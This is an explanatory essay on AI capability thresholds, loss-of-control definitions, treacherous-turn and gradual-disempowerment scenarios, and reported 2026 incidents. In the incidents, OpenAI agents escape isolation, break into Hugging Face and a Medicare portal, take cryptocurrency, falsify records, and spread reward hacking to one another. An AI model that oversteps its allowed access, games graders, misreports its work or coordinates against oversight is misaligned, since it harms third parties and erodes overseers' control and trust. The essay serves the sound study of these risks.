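3. Perplexity is 1 divided by that average, so it is 4.

The model had a perplexity of 4, meaning that it was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Perplexity is the exponential of the pre-training loss, so the loss of 2.2 at which some abilities emerged in Du and colleagues' models corresponds to a perplexity of about 9.

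Perplexity has some advantages as the basis for a limit. Developers can measure it throughout training, before anyone uses the model, and it avoids the sudden jumps that all-or-nothing marking can cause. But a limit on how far AI may exceed people also needs a human score for comparison, and the human score for perplexity is an odd benchmark. Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models of the time beat people at this task. Those models were far less capable than people at most work, so outperforming people at predicting text is weak evidence of what a model can do.

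Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. It is also easy to game. If a model assigns 80% probability to the right token and 20% to a wrong one, its developer can flatten these to 60% and 40%. The perplexity on that token then rises from 1.25 to 1.67, so the model looks weaker even though it still ranks the right token first.

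Kaplan's other objection is that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company at the limit could keep improving its models that way. This seems the most serious problem, because *METR Time Horizons* attributed much of the recent growth in time horizons to reinforcement learning. Kaplan's points are objections to using perplexity alone more than to having a shared limit, which could use several measures at once, including tests of finished models.

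### Whether to draw lines in advance

A company about to release a model has a strong incentive to decide that the model is safe. Mowshowitz therefore wants companies to honour thresholds even when crossing one seems harmless, because people in a hurry will find reasons why it shouldn't count. He would let companies relax a rule when they have good evidence, since otherwise nobody would write strict rules, but he thinks they do so too readily when a release is imminent. He expects a company to rewrite or work around a threshold that it crosses harmlessly, and to take precautions with an obviously dangerous model even if the model falls short of the threshold. If he is right, companies act on their own judgement, and thresholds mainly determine when they have to explain their decisions.

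A numerical threshold is still useful. Because Anthropic's policy contained one, the company had to compare its pace with that number in August, and METR could then object that 1.97 was hardly less than 2. If the policy had mentioned only "significant" acceleration, METR would have had much less to dispute.

The precision can also mislead. Nobody has shown that danger rises sharply when research becomes twice as fast, rather than 1.7 or three times as fast. METR thought the risk from the July models was low whether or not they had crossed the threshold. Readers may imagine a sudden change in the world when they hear that a company has met its threshold, or relax too soon when they hear that it hasn't. Experts also disagree about what AI's growing role in research means. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology,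 describes some observers who expect full automation and rapid acceleration, and others who regard AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

A policy threshold makes more sense as a deadline for safeguards than as an estimate of where danger begins. The deadline then needs to come early, and the company needs to have said in advance what it will do. Anthropic's declaration falls short on the second requirement, since the company was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold when it announced that it had.

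The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, aims to work with developers, evaluators and government safety bodies to identify thresholds that don't depend on one company's policy, and procedures for escalating concerns. It started its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* with a grant of $875,000, and said at the launch that there were no agreed signals for when self-improving behaviour should trigger closer monitoring. Jackson, who leads the initiative, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

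Thresholds based on how an AI system is configured could be easier to check than thresholds based on the pace of progress. For example, whether the system can start a training run without a person's approval is a yes-or-no question that needs no baseline or error bars. It also bears more directly on who can stop the process. But Anthropic warned investors that AI-driven research may become difficult for any person or group "to understand and control", and a rule about approvals wouldn't prevent that, because a person can approve a training run without understanding what the AI system has changed.

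## Loss of control in theory and in recorded incidents

Someone who approves a training run without understanding what an AI system has changed still has some control over it, but not much. Lawmakers and researchers define loss of control differently, so the same event can meet one definition and fall well short of another.

### Definitions and degrees

In a report for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that definitions of loss of control differ on whether people must be unable to regain it. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review that around thirty governments support, uses the term only for cases with no clear path to regaining control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily require this. A US bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines loss of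 control much more broadly. Read literally, it covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope, including an agent that deletes a file it should have kept. California's Senate Bill 53 requires companies to report loss of control of an advanced model only if it causes death or injury.

Stix and colleagues collected 12 scenarios from earlier writing and placed them on two scales. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm. They then divided the scenarios into three degrees:

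- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. People can contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The boundaries are deliberately rough. Stix and colleagues use economic damage as a stand-in for both severity and persistence, and they define a deviation as anything below the level at which US agencies treat an event as national in scale. This makes the degrees easier to apply, but it can miss a serious loss of control. An AI system that gained control of important computers and did nothing with them would cause very little economic damage until it acted.

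Stix and colleagues also introduce a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough ability, resources and permissions to cause loss of control if something goes wrong, such as an ordinary malfunction or a system having the wrong aims. A company could reach this state by giving an existing model more permissions. They recommend limiting what AI systems can reach and do, partly because researchers know little about which abilities lead to loss of control.

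### Sudden takeover by a system that hides its aims

Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe how developers could suddenly lose control of an AI system. In their scenario, the system ends up with aims its developers did not intend. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so the system has a reason to take power. It behaves well while it is weak, because an attempt would only get it retrained or shut down, and tries to take power once it expects to succeed. Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn".

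This route involves a threshold, so a system's behaviour can change suddenly even if its abilities grow smoothly. Suppose a system values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0, and carrying on as it is at 90. It should attempt a takeover only when its chance of success exceeds 90%. If that chance starts at 10% and rises by ten points a year, the system behaves perfectly for eight years and then tries to take over.

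A system that valued its present situation at only 20 would try after about a year, when it would probably fail and so give people a warning. One that expected its developers to replace it soon might also try early. The sudden route is therefore most dangerous if systems are patient and judge their own chances well. A discontinuity would increase the danger, because a system could go from having no real chance of winning to being likely to win, without a period in between when it might try and fail.

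There is some evidence that models can behave deceptively. Apollo Research found that several leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, would try to disable oversight or deceive their developers when strongly instructed to pursue a goal. Fortune (2026) describes a case in which Claude 3 Opus copied what it believed were its own weights to another server and then lied about it. The strong instructions matter because Bostrom's argument depends on a system adopting such a plan without being pressed to.

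### Gradual loss of influence

Christiano described a slower route to loss of control in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. AI is good at improving whatever people can measure, but many things people care about are hard to measure. A police force that asks an AI system to reduce reported burglaries may get fewer burglaries, or it may get a reporting system so tiresome that victims give up reporting. People notice and correct this while the system is weak, but they may not be able to tell which has happened once it is much better than they are at producing good figures and other AI systems write the summaries they rely on.

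In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) extend this to whole societies. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI can do the work, they need people less, and voters and workers lose some of their power to object. Each decision to hand control to AI can be sensible on its own, since a company that keeps people in charge of decisions AI makes better will lose business to one that does not. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence without any single transformative advance in AI and without any system being hostile.

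In other accounts, gradual loss of control ends suddenly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines it as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weakens society until one critical event sets off a catastrophe. The second half of Christiano's essay describes a similar path, in which training produces some systems that seek influence, society comes to depend on them, and many of them fail at once in a crisis such as a war.

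| Route | Threshold | Jump in ability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treacherous turn | The point at which a system expects to win | Not needed, but removes early warnings | Slow progress would do, but fast progress leaves less time for testing |
| Gradual disempowerment | None needed, though recovery may become impossible at some point | Not needed | Faster than laws and institutions can adapt |
| Gradual dependence, then breakdown | The point at which society can't recover if its AI systems fail | Not needed, as the sudden change is in society | The same |

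The gradual routes require AI to keep improving for a long time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. A long plateau in AI might give institutions time to catch up, but it would not return decisions people had already handed over.

Stix and colleagues leave gradual disempowerment out of Apollo's three degrees of loss of control because it is so uncertain. This is a weakness, since some specialists consider a slow loss more likely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually, and its scale ends at a fifth level, where corrective measures no longer work.

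### The case that AI is an ordinary technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt both routes. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that inventions change society only as fast as organisations can adopt them, which usually takes decades. During that time, people can apply methods already used on other risky technologies, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and strict limits on permissions. Companies have a commercial reason to do so, because a system nobody can control is a bad product. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect supervising AI to become a growing share of human work, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose their part in the work.

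Narayanan and Kapoor reply to the treacherous turn that a system would have to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. This would catch unreliable systems, but not the deceptive system described above, because its eight years of perfect behaviour would look exactly like trustworthiness. They regard such deception as an engineering problem and think developers can learn to detect it. Whether they are right depends on how good the detection gets, and the events of 2026 provide some evidence on that.

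### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on difficult hacking problems. Each agent worked on its own problem and was meant to have no contact with the others and no internet access. Many of them got around both restrictions, set up a shared message board and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible. Nothing suggests that it was far larger than other models of its time.

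The best figures on scale come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), for which three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

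The trouble began about two months before the attack on Hugging Face, when an agent left the first message for others during training on 12 May. Staff noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know what it meant. Their repairs happened to wipe the message board, and by 8 July agents had built another. The attack ran from about 10 to 13 July. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. On 19 July, almost ten weeks after the first message, a security alert led OpenAI to start shutting the tests down.

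The agents were apparently trying to pass the tests. Of the 898 problems, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these were probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the board. Many agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had done it, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI describes looking up solutions online as a main cause of the incident, while Wijk and colleagues found that by the time of the attack the agents mainly wanted clues about the scoring program. The program did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

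The intruders obtained some private data and credentials from Hugging Face. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. It paused some of its training, and in late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

On Apollo's scale this was a deviation. No published estimate puts the damage near the level of a national emergency, and OpenAI could shut the tests down once it knew about them. The agents were persistent enough to rebuild their message board, but they depended on computing time that OpenAI had given them. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply when many of their runs ended on 12 July, including those of all the attack's main coordinators.

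The incident was plainly a loss of control under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, but not under the International AI Safety Report's definition, because OpenAI had a clear way to regain control. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, called it a textbook case. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and said that current models make loss-of-control incidents possible, without saying that one had occurred.

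People also disagree about what failed. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that one accident can often be described in two ways. When a space shuttle broke up after launching on a cold morning, one could blame the decision to launch or the rubber seal that failed in the cold. In OpenAI's case, one could blame the agents' aims or the barriers that failed to contain the agents.

The evidence on the barriers favours Narayanan and Kapoor. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards that protect its customers. When it later gave the model the instructions and software used with ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure in such tests fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe could not have prevented this incident, because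 it happened before the model had any customers.

### The Medicare portal and OpenAI's other cases

A smaller incident shows how long a failure can go unnoticed. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records or personal information, deleted anything or kept its access.

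OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of runs. It emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, 83 days after the event, and nobody there noticed the email until the next afternoon. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). By severity this is a clear deviation. Its persistence was also low, but only because the agent finished its task, not because anyone stopped it.

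By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour, dating from January to 6 October. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. They include these:

- An internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. Its written reasoning questioned several times whether this was ethical. OpenAI rated the case critical.
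- On 26 June a model made a payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet to complete a task. It reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned". OpenAI found out in September.
- On 6 October a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found.

Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* reports that the first six cases under OpenAI's new reporting rules included models hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online. In a case that researchers made public before OpenAI did, agents reportedly made over 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki from mid-May. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. All of these appear to be deviations as well,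 although outsiders can judge the damage only from what OpenAI has chosen to describe.

The published cases are also not a sound basis for comparing companies. IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic's models had also escaped from a test environment. Of the 24 cases that METR's collection *Documented AI Agent Incidents* took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. That split probably reflects which company's documents contained enough detail in the spring more than whose agents behaved worse. The cluster in May and June could likewise reflect a bad batch of models or the period that OpenAI searched hardest. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not cover such events, so the public record depends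 on what companies volunteer.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

At Hugging Face, being in a group seems to have changed what individual agents were willing to do. One agent recognised that it should not harm a real company's computers and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

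*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this kind of influence in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The honest options were to submit correct code that failed the test or to report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

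When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The models' weights were the same, so their abilities had not changed. In a further experiment with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, a single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86%, a jump that people would call an emergent ability if it appeared on a graph of model size.

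An AI reviewer that checked the code approved only one cheat in 172, but 34% of the agents who saw the rejected cheats still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this number to 12, and a second warning reduced it to two. But most agents ignored a warning if the record already showed the cheat as accepted.

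According to Vaid, agents may copy an accepted cheat because they take its acceptance as permission, or simply because it shows them a method that works. Both seem to play a part. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so permission matters, but the 68% who still copied suggest that having a method matters too.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. None of the work carried an "accepted" label. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% of agents in the round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

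An agent has to cheat first, but in a large group that is likely. In one experiment with teams of 256, two of 159 agents cheated without seeing another agent do so. If agents cheat independently at that rate, the chance that at least one in a team of 256 does so is about 96%. A company that tested the agents one at a time would see a rate of just over 1% and might reasonably consider the model safe.

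The results are limited because every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. In one team experiment, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy, largely because their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The habit also did not always last, and all 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rule on a second problem. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating therefore does not inevitably spread, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one.

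The number of agents and what they can see of one another's work can change behaviour as sharply as a new model could. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not use either factor to define their policy thresholds for AI research.

### Christiano's warning and the sceptics

In November 2026 Christiano told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia reported that he worries training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. He raised the same concern in his 2019 essay, but over a much longer timescale. It does not depend on a sudden jump in ability, which he has long argued is unlikely.

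The recorded incidents fit the first part of his argument well. The Hugging Face agents spent days trying to fool a scoring program. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had then reinforced it. In the hospital data case, the automated grader did not consistently flag what the model had done, and marked some of its responses correct and others incorrect. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as saying that when a scoring program misses the cheating, "it pays out anyway".

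Many people find the same events less alarming. In *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, the security researcher Hamiel (2026) accepts that AI has made real advances in hacking but urges perspective, because the world is complex and such advances often don't have the effects people expect. An expert quoted by Scientific American called OpenAI's testing "totally normal". On this view, the incident was an accident that happened because a company gave hacking tools to a program with reduced safeguards and monitored it poorly.

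A related argument is that the agents were only doing what OpenAI had told them to do. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* replies that this is how people always expected misalignment to look. In the best-known thought experiment, an AI system destroys the world because somebody told it to make paperclips. The reply is fair. It shows that the incident is the kind of event people expected, but gives little indication of how far it is from a catastrophe.

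That distance still looks large. The agents were trying to pass a test, whereas a takeover would require systems with much broader aims. They also ran on computers that OpenAI could switch off, and no published case involves a system that kept going after its developers tried to stop it. But Wijk and colleagues found that some agents pursued more than their own scores, risking failure on their own tasks to gather information for the group.

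The evidence on deception is mixed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, said in July that the incident showed no sign of scheming or of attempts to mislead users. A month later Wijk and colleagues reported that at least 20% of the agents whose records they examined had been interested in falsifying them, and about 7% had done so on a small scale. In every case they saw, the intended target was the scoring program, not people. These agents differ from Bostrom's patient system, which would have behaved well throughout, but they were practising a skill that such a system would need.

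It is also hard to know how reassuring the absence of worse incidents is. A successful treacherous turn would have no recorded precursors, so the published cases come from systems that hid their behaviour badly or not at all. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Investigators already need AI to find out what AI has done. Wijk and colleagues had six days to go through about 1,300 very long transcripts, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as "often unreliable". This is a small example of the gradual route to loss of control, in which people hand over a job because they have no practical way to do it themselves.
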